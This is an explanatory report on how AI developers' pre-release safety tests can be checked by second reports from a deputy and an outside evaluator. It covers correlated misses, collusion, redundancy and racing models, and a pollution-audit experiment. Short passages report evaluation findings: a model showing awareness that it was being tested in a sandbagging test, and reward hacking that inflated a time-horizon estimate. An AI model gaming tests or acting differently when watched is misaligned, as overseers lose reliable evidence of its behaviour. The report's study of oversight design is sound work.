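# Independent checking of an AI developer's safety tests by second reports from inside and outside the company

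## How separate reports on the same safety tests work

Before an AI developer releases a new model, its own staff usually test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and report their findings to the company's leaders. In duplicate reporting, someone who did not run the tests reports on them separately as a check on the staff's account, so the person who decides on release has more than one report to read. The second report may come from a senior colleague or an outside organisation, and some arrangements use both.

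In its fullest form, this arrangement gives the chief executive three reports on the same safety tests. The test team writes the first. A second in command who took no part in the testing and does not answer to the testers writes an internal second report, and an outside contractor writes an external one. The chief executive compares the reports before release and finds out why any of them disagree. How useful this is depends on details such as where each report gets its data. If all three rely on one team's summary table, they are little better than a single report.

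Separate reports respond to a common worry about people marking their own work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, on a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that release dates put pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

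### What the tests measure and where the results go

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes several kinds of test in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Capability tests measure what a model can do, which matters for safety when the ability is dangerous, like breaking into a secured computer network. Propensity tests measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, for instance to deceive its user. Safeguard tests check whether attacks can get past a model's protections, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only other tools, such as internet search.

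Tests for dangerous abilities are the most elaborate. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides them into three types. Relative capability assessments rely on standard benchmarks, bottleneck assessments test the skills that experts think an attacker would most need, and threat simulations stage a realistic scenario.

None of these produces a score that depends only on the model. The score also depends on elicitation (the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance) and on the harness, the software that presents the tasks and manages the model's tools and memory. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the British government's AI Security Institute. When its testers raised the budget on a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million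 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. Two honest testers can therefore report quite different results for the same model, and a chief executive who doesn't know this may misread their disagreement.

Several kinds of document cover the tests or their results. A safety framework is a policy, published in advance, that sets out which tests the developer will run and what it must do if a result crosses a threshold. A system card comes out with the model and describes the tests and their results, though according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the details of how a company reached those results can be scant. A risk report argues, with evidence, how much risk the company's models pose. The first report is a separate, internal account for the people deciding on release, who may read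 it well before the public sees anything.

### From a frozen model to a decision

Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies whose models they test. But most steps in a duplicate report have some counterpart in current practice, and those counterparts show where the difficulties are.

The company begins by freezing the model. Developers keep adjusting a model until late in the process, and if the test team and the contractor examine different versions, comparing their reports reveals little. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the final launch candidates. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the one the public will get, with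 the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also requests a version without the safeguards, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. Someone then has to confirm that the company ships the same model it froze. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale of audit strength in which auditors make that check from the second level up, and the proposal places the best current practice at the first level.

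The team should also settle its protocol before it starts, deciding which questions to include, how to word the prompts and how to score the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that testers sometimes have to refine a protocol as they go, and asks them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A second reporter can use that record to check whether the team tried several scoring rules and kept the one that gave the most flattering results.

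Next comes the raw data, meaning the full transcripts of what the model did, which can reveal a good deal that scores alone don't. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose in a setting where high scores might block its deployment. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, so someone who saw only the scores would have reported a clean pass. But the records of its intermediate reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was a test in 52% of those samples, against 0% in the comparison condition.

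Each reporter then writes without seeing the others' conclusions. This rule is slightly awkward to combine with the previous one, since the second reporters need the first team's transcripts but must not see the team's interpretation of them. Current practice also looks weakest here. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving the outside testers of GPT-5 some of the company's own results, to make the expected gains in capability concrete. That probably helped the testers decide where to look, but it means they did not start blind. Brundage and colleagues also want secure test environments in which the company can neither watch nor affect the auditors' tests.

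To compare the reports, the chief executive (or more likely someone on the chief executive's staff) needs them in a common form. The list of disclosures in OpenAI's playbook would work. It covers what claim the test supports, which system the testers used and with what safeguards, how much budget they allowed, how they drew out the model's performance, and how they checked for distortions. Many apparent conflicts should then be explained by differences between the tests, such as one tester allowing ten times the budget.

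If the two reports still conflict, rerunning the disputed test with both reporters present makes more sense than averaging their figures, because one figure may contain a scoring bug. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not unduly influence its conclusions. They would send disputes over access to independent mediation, and if a company withheld material without good reason, they would have auditors draw an adverse inference from the refusal.

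When the reporters cannot settle a disagreement, the decision-maker should receive the dissent in the dissenter's own words. OpenAI came fairly close to this when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. It collected structured recommendations from outside reviewers over several weeks, published which ones it had adopted, and gave reasons for not adopting the others. But OpenAI wrote that record itself, and a reviewer might have explained differently why a rejected recommendation mattered.

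### What "independent validation" can mean

A company that announces independent validation of its tests might mean any of four activities, and they catch different mistakes.

Replication means running the same test again to see whether the result recurs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it tends to reveal errors in the original code, biased scoring, and results that shift when a prompt is reworded slightly. Assessors seldom repeat everything, and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Replication needs a near-identical model and exact documentation, which are hard to get, and even then the model's outputs vary from run to run. The UK AI Security Institute reports that members of the international network agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development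 Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists replication by others among the reasons for disclosure. A rerun cannot expose a test that measures the wrong thing, since such a test can produce the same misleading result again.

Reanalysis re-examines existing data without running the model again. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, did this with GPT-5.4. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a system can complete at a given reliability. OpenAI reports that the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a system gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR was correcting its own figures, but a deputy with the transcripts could correct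 a test team's figures in the same way. Reanalysis cannot reveal an ability that the original runs never drew out.

In a methodological review, reviewers examine whether the tests and the reasoning support the conclusion, again without rerunning anything. They might ask whether a set of hacking puzzles measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles, or whether questions about pathogens test anything beyond general microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum treats reviewing the step from test results to the release decision as a separate "holistic review". It also concedes that reviewing a method cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Sometimes, though, review is the only practical choice. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to repeat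 that. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to reviewers' comments.

Finally, an outsider can test the model with its own methods. This can reveal risks that nobody inside the company thought to look for, and it lets the outsider control who sees its questions. SecureBio, for example, keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the tasks it has shared. But a mismatch with the first report is harder to interpret, because both the test and the setup have changed.

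The Frontier Model Forum instead sorts outside assessments by purpose: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation checks the developer's existing work through replication or methodological review. Reanalysis also fits here, although the Forum does not list it separately. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means that an outsider contributes expertise or labor to the developer's own assessment. This is useful, but it does not produce a second report. For example, a virologist who designs the company's biology test has helped write the first report, so the company cannot count her as a check on it.

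### What makes a checker independent

A checker can also be independent in some ways but not others. The most important factors here are who pays and chooses the checker, whom the checker reports to, what the checker may see and who may publish the findings.

Outside assessors can depend financially on the companies they assess. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results. Assessors who decline a fee can still depend on the company in other ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports its disclosure that working with unreleased models and using company products for free "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". As a remedy, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the leading companies would all pay into.

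A pooled fund would not by itself settle who picks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want the full, unredacted findings to go to executives and the board. If the auditor reports to the head of the test team, that person can soften the findings before the chief executive reads them.

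Assessors' rights to publish their findings vary a lot. The sample contract terms that OpenAI released require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work; the company says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy. SecureBio, which has tested several OpenAI models before release, lets developers identify confidential business information but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable results. These two positions are hard to reconcile, so much must depend on the wording of each contract. Limits on publication may matter little for the decision inside the company, since the chief executive can read an unpublished report, but they matter to people outside, who can read only what is published.

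The deputy has a large advantage in access. A second in command can call up any transcript, question the engineer who wrote the scoring code, and find out which tests the team dropped. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access as of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. But the deputy's pay, reputation and working relationships are tied to the company, and often to the launch in question, while a contractor has less at stake in any single release. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because a contractor who hopes for repeat business has an incentive to be agreeable, and a board could protect a deputy by removing launch bonuses. The argument for having both reports is that they have different weaknesses. That argument fails if the contractor works only from material the deputy selected, because anything the deputy missed or left out will be missing from both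 reports.

### Whether any developer requires both reports

The industry's general descriptions of its own practice do not require both a senior insider and an outside contractor to report on the same test results before release. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders and sufficiently independent internal assessors may test a model by their own methods, but it does not ask for both. It describes what its members do or have considered, because prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". OpenAI's account of external testing covers only outsiders. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that comes closer to such a rule. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and its only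 internal commitment is monitoring, which the test team itself could do.

Some developers may still have such a rule. A binding one would most likely be in a company's own safety framework or private procedures, and general descriptions of the industry could easily leave it out. The closest published case is Anthropic's, where since 2025 an internal team and METR have both reviewed a risk report that already contains the company's argument about what its evidence means.

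## Theory of what a second report adds and why it gets skipped

A second report is useful when it catches faults the first report missed. It does so less often when the two reporters tend to miss the same faults, as a worked example with invented figures shows.

### How often two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of two checkers has a chance p of missing it. If their misses are independent, meaning that one checker is equally likely to miss the fault whether or not the other does, the chance that both miss it is p². With p = 0.2, each checker alone misses one fault in five, and the pair misses one in 25.

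Checkers who share data, methods or incentives are unlikely to be independent. The correlation ρ measures how closely their misses go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always miss the same faults). To derive the formula, give a checker a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has a variance, or spread, of p(1−p). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both checkers miss, minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so rearranging gives:

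chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1−p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The second checker cuts the misses from 20% to 12%, whereas an independent one would cut them to 4%. The correlated checker therefore catches 40% of what the first one missed, compared with 80% for an independent checker.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers share nothing and never speak. Suppose a third of serious faults are subtle, and each checker misses 60% of the subtle ones but none of the obvious ones. Each checker then misses 20% of all faults. Together they miss 36% of the subtle third, which is 12% of all faults, the same as if ρ were 0.5. Keeping the reporters apart while they write therefore removes only some of the correlation. To remove the rest, the second reporter has to be good at finding the faults the first finds hard, which usually takes different methods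 or expertise.

A second checker can be useful even if it is less accurate than the first. Suppose a test team misses 20% of faults and a contractor misses 40%, but their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of faults. A deputy who misses only 20% but shares many of the team's blind spots might leave 12% of faults missed by both. This is probably the best theoretical argument for hiring an outsider, because it holds even though outsiders usually have less access than a deputy and miss some faults as a result.

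### What the chief executive can conclude

The chief executive doesn't know whether the model has a fault and has to judge from the reports. Suppose that 10% of models that reach this stage have a serious fault, and that each checker raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. A single checker passes 20 of the faulty models and 855 of the sound ones, so 20 of its 875 clean reports, or about 2.3%, are wrong. The same arithmetic works for two reports if their false alarms are independent, even where their misses are not.

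| | One report | Two independent reports | Two correlated reports (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that every checker misses a serious fault | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Chance of a serious fault when all reports are clean | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance that a sound model gets at least one false alarm | 5% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The last row shows the drawback of adding a second report. If either report can block a release, the chance of blocking a sound model rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. Over 1,000 models, the company needlessly delays about 43 more of them. An independent second checker stops 16 more faulty models, and a correlated one stops 8. The correlated checker therefore causes more than five needless delays for each extra faulty model it stops, compared with fewer than three for the independent one.

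Blocking a release only when both reporters object would be a mistake, even for a company that dislikes false alarms. The rule would almost eliminate false alarms, but the company would release 36% of faulty models with independent checkers and 28% with correlated ones, compared with 20% with a single report.

If one report is clean and the other finds a serious fault, the chief executive should be more worried than with no reports at all. On these figures, the split verdict raises the chance of a fault from 10% before testing to 27% if the checkers are independent, or 16% if they are correlated.

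### Estimating the faults that nobody found

When two reporters each list the faults they found, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

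Suppose the first reporter finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reporter found half of the first reporter's 12. If the second reporter also found about half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen.

In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) estimate the number of unseen faults by multiplying the number that only the first inspector found by the number that only the second found, then dividing by the number that both found. Here that is 6 × 4 ÷ 6 = 4. The formula can be biased when the numbers are small, so they recommend a correction by the statistician Chapman, which here means dividing by 7 instead of 6 and gives 3.4 unseen faults.

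Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 faults and the reporters still find 12 and 10, but 8 faults appear on both lists because both reporters worked from the same selection of transcripts. The formula now gives a total of 15, and the reporters have found 14, so it implies that only 1 fault is left when there are actually 6. The more the reporters have in common, the fewer remaining faults the formula implies, and the less the chief executive should trust it. The estimate is also too low when some faults are harder to find than others, because both reporters find the obvious ones and neither finds many of the subtle ones.

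This happens in practice too. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) applied several versions of the method to inspections by software professionals at NASA. The inspectors had searched for defects in requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. The researchers already knew which defects each document contained; one, for a cash machine, had 29. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were worst with fewer than four inspectors, where no version was accurate enough to rely on. Duplicate reporting on AI tests falls in that range because it involves two or three reporters.

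El-Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic, partly because they asked an easier question. They simulated 48,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects and checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting it again. Even an inaccurate estimate can do that. If inspectors have found 10 of 30 defects, a wild overestimate of the total would still lead them to keep looking, which is the right decision. Chapman's version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. A high estimate of unseen faults therefore gives a chief executive good reason to order more tests, but a low one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

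Two reports alone cannot show whether the reporters were independent. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of work deaths in Norway, gives an example of hidden dependence. When the police and the labour inspectorate hear of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably learns of it from them and records it on the death certificate, so the two records agree partly because one led to the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of hospital data, recommends at least three sources for this reason. A company that gets a first report, an internal second report and an external one would have three, provided that each reporter lists the faults before seeing the other lists.

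Planting faults is another way to measure a checker. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills, who proposed adding known faults to a program before testing and counting how many the testers found. An AI developer could similarly add altered transcripts to the test data, or include a model trained to misbehave in a known way. If both checkers miss the same planted faults, the company learns something about ρ as well as p. Briand and colleagues attribute the main objection to Musa: planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. A good score may therefore overstate the checker's ability, though a bad score is still informative.

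### When a checker gains by agreeing

So far both checkers have reported everything they found, but a checker may also keep quiet about a fault because someone rewards them for it. Economists call this collusion and have worked out how an owner might prevent it.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) presents a model in which shareholders employ a manager who knows things about the business that they don't. They can use auditors to check the manager, but the manager can bribe an auditor to file a false report. In this model, internal auditors cost nothing to use but may take the bribe, while external auditors are costly and never collude. The best contract for the shareholders may be to use the internal auditor and send in an external one at random.

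In an AI company, the manager might correspond to an executive who wants the launch to go ahead, and the internal auditor to the deputy who writes the internal second report. The bribe would usually be something other than cash, such as a promotion, a bonus tied to the launch date, or simply staying on good terms with a colleague, which could work just as well.

Random audits can be enough because the deputy has to consider the chance of exposure. Suppose keeping quiet is worth $1m to the deputy, exposure would cost the deputy $5m, and an external audit always uncovers the truth. If the company orders an external audit of more than one release in five, chosen at random, the deputy can expect to lose money by keeping quiet. The company gets most of the deterrence without paying for an external audit every time.

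But this argument is about dishonesty, and random audits do little about honest mistakes. The threat of an audit doesn't stop a deputy from overlooking a fault, and the external auditor can catch that fault only in a release the auditor examines. If the main worry is a shared blind spot, the external auditor has to report on every release where a missed fault would be serious. The probability example and the collusion model therefore lead to different audit schedules, and a company should decide which problem it has before choosing one.

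The model also implies that punishing the manager more harshly makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest, because a manager with more to lose will offer a larger bribe. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) gives a simple version of the calculation. The owner has to reward the auditor for exposing the manager, and the reward must match what the bribe would be worth to the auditor. Suppose that hiding a test result is worth $10m to the executive, and that favours lose half their value on the way to the deputy because they are awkward to arrange. The reward then has to be $5m. Favours are harder to pass on if the executive has no say over the deputy's pay or promotion, so a separate reporting line reduces the reward needed, which is a better argument for it than the usual appeal to integrity.

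Rewards have their own drawback, since the owner can't tell which auditors are honest and ends up rewarding them all. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, weigh this cost against the weaker deterrence that comes from tolerating some dishonest auditors. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) study owners who cannot commit in advance to an audit. They find that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't help. They use this result to explain why owners want independent external auditors.

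All this assumes that the outsider is honest, an assumption experimenters have tested by changing who pays the auditor. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée suppose instead that both checkers would take a bribe. The owner can still get the truth by rewarding a checker who exposes the other's lie. If their reports disagree, the one who told the truth can prove it and collects the reward, and the one who lied pays a penalty. Suppose the manager would gain $10m from a false report, and so can offer each checker at most $5m. If the reward and the penalty are $6m each, a checker does better by telling the truth whatever the other does. If the other is honest, lying loses $1m and telling the truth loses nothing. If the other lies, joining in earns $5m and exposing the lie earns $6m.

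Kofman and Lawarrée say such arrangements aren't more common mainly because doubling every check is expensive. They add that the scheme requires the checkers not to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly. A deputy and a contractor who work together on every release would communicate and would play the game repeatedly.

To save money, the owner might send the second checker only some of the time, after the first has filed a clean report. In their model, this stops collusion if the owner sometimes tells the second checker that they are second, without letting the manager know whether it has done so. It fails if the checkers always know their order or never know it. A second checker who knows that someone has already taken a bribe can earn a reward by exposing it, and so demands a larger bribe than the manager can profitably pay. An AI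 company could hardly use this method, since the deputy and the contractor both know who is first and who is second. It would have to send both every time or find an outsider who is hard to corrupt.

These models also assume, unrealistically, that bribed checkers know exactly what they are hiding. In the 1996 model, supervisors learn the truth without error, so p is zero. A deputy in a real company is more likely to interpret an ambiguous result favorably, and may never think of this as dishonest. There would be no lie to prove, so penalties for proven lying wouldn't apply.

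### When each checker relies on the other

A second checker can also make the first one worse. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security.

Sagan's first reason is common-mode error, where backups that should be separate fail together, or the backup itself introduces a new way to fail. An extra guard, for example, might help an intruder, and an outside evaluator with deep access to a model is another way the model could leak. The second is social shirking, where people put in less effort because they think someone else will catch what they miss. The third is overcompensation, where people feel safer because of the backup and take more risks.

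In the invented example, a little shirking is enough to cancel the benefit of a second report. One checker working alone misses 20% of faults. If two checkers each relax because of the other and their individual miss rates rise to about 45%, they still miss 20% of faults between them, even if their misses are independent. If their misses are correlated with ρ = 0.5, a rise to about 31% is enough. Overcompensation can also cancel the benefit. Suppose the company feels reassured by having two reports and starts putting forward models with a 20% chance of a serious fault instead of 10%. The chance of a fault after two clean but correlated reports is then 3.2%, compared with 2.3% after a single clean report before the change.

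Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, not that it usually does. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism makes sense, but it can't measure how strong the effect is among real guards, let alone people who test AI models.

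Sensible design can help with each problem. To limit shirking, each reporter can sign a separate conclusion, written before reading the other's, so that neither can later claim that finding the fault was the other's job. Planted faults also help, because they show whether a checker's effort has dropped. To limit overcompensation, the company can set the test team's budget and the release thresholds before it commissions the second report, and refuse to cut the budget or loosen the thresholds afterwards. Common-mode error is harder to prevent. The second reporter can pull data directly from the test logs instead of relying on the team's summary, but a bug in the test harness will still affect both reports unless someone runs the tests on different software.

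Some of these remedies conflict. Telling the reporters nothing about each other discourages shirking, but it also prevents them from dividing the work, so both may spend a week on the same obvious faults. If they divide the work, they cover more tests, but neither checks the other's work. A reasonable compromise would be for both to examine the few tests that decide the release and split the rest.

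### Why a developer skips a check that is worth doing

Even a well-designed second report takes time, and a developer who delays a launch loses money. A developer that cares only about its own costs will commission the report if

chance of a missed fault × chance that the check catches it × loss × share of the loss it bears > cost of delay

In the earlier example, 10% of models have a serious fault and the first report has a 20% chance of missing it, so there is a 2% chance that a model has a fault the first report missed. Suppose a second report has a 50% chance of catching that fault, releasing the faulty model would cause a $10bn loss, and the delay costs $50m. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $10bn = $100m to society as a whole, twice what it costs. But if the developer bears only 20% of the loss, and users, bystanders and other companies bear the rest, the check is worth only $20m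 to the developer. That is less than the $50m cost of the delay, so the developer skips the check.

The developer doesn't have to be reckless or mistaken about the risk to skip the check, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A better check doesn't fix this, because an independent second reporter who catches 80% of missed faults would be worth $160m to society but only $32m to the developer.

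The same reasoning explains why developers shorten checks as well as skip them. Suppose the $50m is the cost of a ten-day review at $5m a day, and the reviewers find the easy faults first. The first day gives them a 20% chance of catching the missed fault, and the other nine days add 30 percentage points. The first day is worth $8m to the developer, so the developer pays for it. The other nine days are worth $60m to society, but they cost $45m and are worth only $12m to the developer. The developer therefore stops after one day, and can then say truthfully that an outsider reviewed its tests.

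Each term in the inequality suggests a remedy. If the law made the developer bear more than 75% of the loss, the last nine days would be worth more to it than the $45m they cost, and it would choose the full check. If the delay cost less than about $1.3m a day, for instance because the contractor had access from the start and worked alongside the test team, the developer would pay for all ten days without any new law. A regulator could also set an expected penalty of more than $33m for stopping early, to cover the gap between the $12m and the $45m. Liability has a limit that the other two remedies lack, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and so will bear only a small share of the loss from a large enough disaster, whatever the law requires.

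The calculation leaves some things out. A second report might win customers who care about safety, which would offset part of the delay. But individual executives make the decision, and one whose bonus depends on launching this quarter may bear far less than 20% of the loss and feel much more of the delay. The 2% is also only a guess, and people under pressure to launch have a reason to guess low.

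Companies skip second checks even when no catastrophe is at stake. El-Emam and Laitenberger report a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of respondents had never reinspected any software. At AT&T, teams passed some modules without a second inspection even though data from the first indicated that they should do one. The researchers who reported the AT&T case had no explanation. The inequality suggests one, though it can't prove it. The people who skipped the second inspection may have been the ones it would have delayed, while others dealt with the defects.

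### What a race does to the calculation

The cost of waiting, fixed at $50m in the delay example, actually depends on what competitors do, because a rival that skips its own second report can launch first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

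The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the cost balance at

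s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Take μ = 1, which means that a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and e = 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or all capabilities are public. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take fewer precautions, because they can win only by taking risks. A developer that has fallen behind would therefore be the most tempted to cut its second report. More teams don't always increase the danger in this case, because if capability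 matters enough, they make it less likely that a weak, careless team wins.

If a second report counts as part of s, the model explains why a company might drop it even though every company would be better off if all of them kept it. Each company would wait for the report if the others did too. This supports a rule that binds all of them, because no company gains a lead from a delay they all share.

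But the model fits AI companies badly. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release AI systems repeatedly, several of them have powerful systems on the market at once, and any of them could cause harm. The model also leaves out later consequences, such as the trust a company may lose next year if it skips a check this year.

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. This is often true of a second report begun after the tests have finished, but much less so of one prepared alongside them. Some checks even help the product, since an AI system that cheats on its tests is likely to cheat on customers' work too. In the model, such a check would raise both safety and the team's score, so no team would have a reason to skip it.

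The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a disaster gives every team zero, so the winner suffers as much as anyone, and it ignores harm to anyone outside the race. In the delay example, the developer bore only 20% of the loss. Combining the model with that example would make skipping the second report more attractive than either suggests separately, because the developer would save time against its rivals and leave most of the damage to others.

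The result about information concerns what teams know about capability. The teams in the model never learn how careful their rivals are, so the model gives no reason to keep second reports on safety secret. If companies could see that their rivals were really doing the checks, each would have less reason to fear that waiting meant losing. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the equilibrium but don't model them. In September 2026, six companies signed roughly this kind of agreement, a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Because the pledge is voluntary, each company still has to guess whether the others will keep it when a launch is running late.

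## Experiments on auditors, reviewers and double checks

Theory can show how a second check might help or backfire, but not how much difference it makes with real people. Researchers have studied this outside AI, in fields including pollution control, software and medicine. They either measured the same thing twice or planted errors and counted how many the checkers caught.

### Auditors who report what the client wants

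The experiment closest to an external second report took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory picks and pays the auditor, much as some AI developers pick and pay their outside evaluators. As safeguards, an auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence over inaccurate reports.

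The low price of audits suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, put the average price at about 24,000 rupees, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile factory, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and inventing the results.

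With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and left the rest alone. For two years, each factory in the reformed group got a randomly assigned auditor, so it couldn't choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor, at first a flat 45,000 rupees an audit. Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

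To learn how accurate auditors were without the reforms, the researchers also sent the colleges' staff to repeat readings at a sample of the unreformed factories near the end of the second year. The auditors there did not know that anyone would check.

At those factories, the auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit. For particulates (solid particles in chimney smoke), auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The true readings varied widely, and some were far below the limit, which rules out the possibility that factories were cleaning up just enough to comply. An auditor who wrote down a figure slightly under the limit saved the cost of measuring and avoided attracting the regulator's attention.

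Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the reformed factories, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the reformed group. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed group still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

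About six months after the last audits, the reformed factories also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

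Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A second report on an AI company's safety tests would probably have just as little effect if the chief executive released models regardless of its findings.

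It is hard to tell how much the repeat measurements contributed, because every reformed factory got the whole package and there were too few factories to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor known for leniency can still win business if factories choose their auditor, even when someone repeats a few readings. Auditors can also take a higher fee and keep inventing figures if nobody repeats any readings.

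Two findings, both weaker than the main result, bear on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the repeat measurements. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests the bonus had an effect, but the comparison is between one year and the next, so something else that changed that year could be responsible. At unreformed factories, auditors became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked one of their other readings, so the repeat measurements may have had some effect by themselves.

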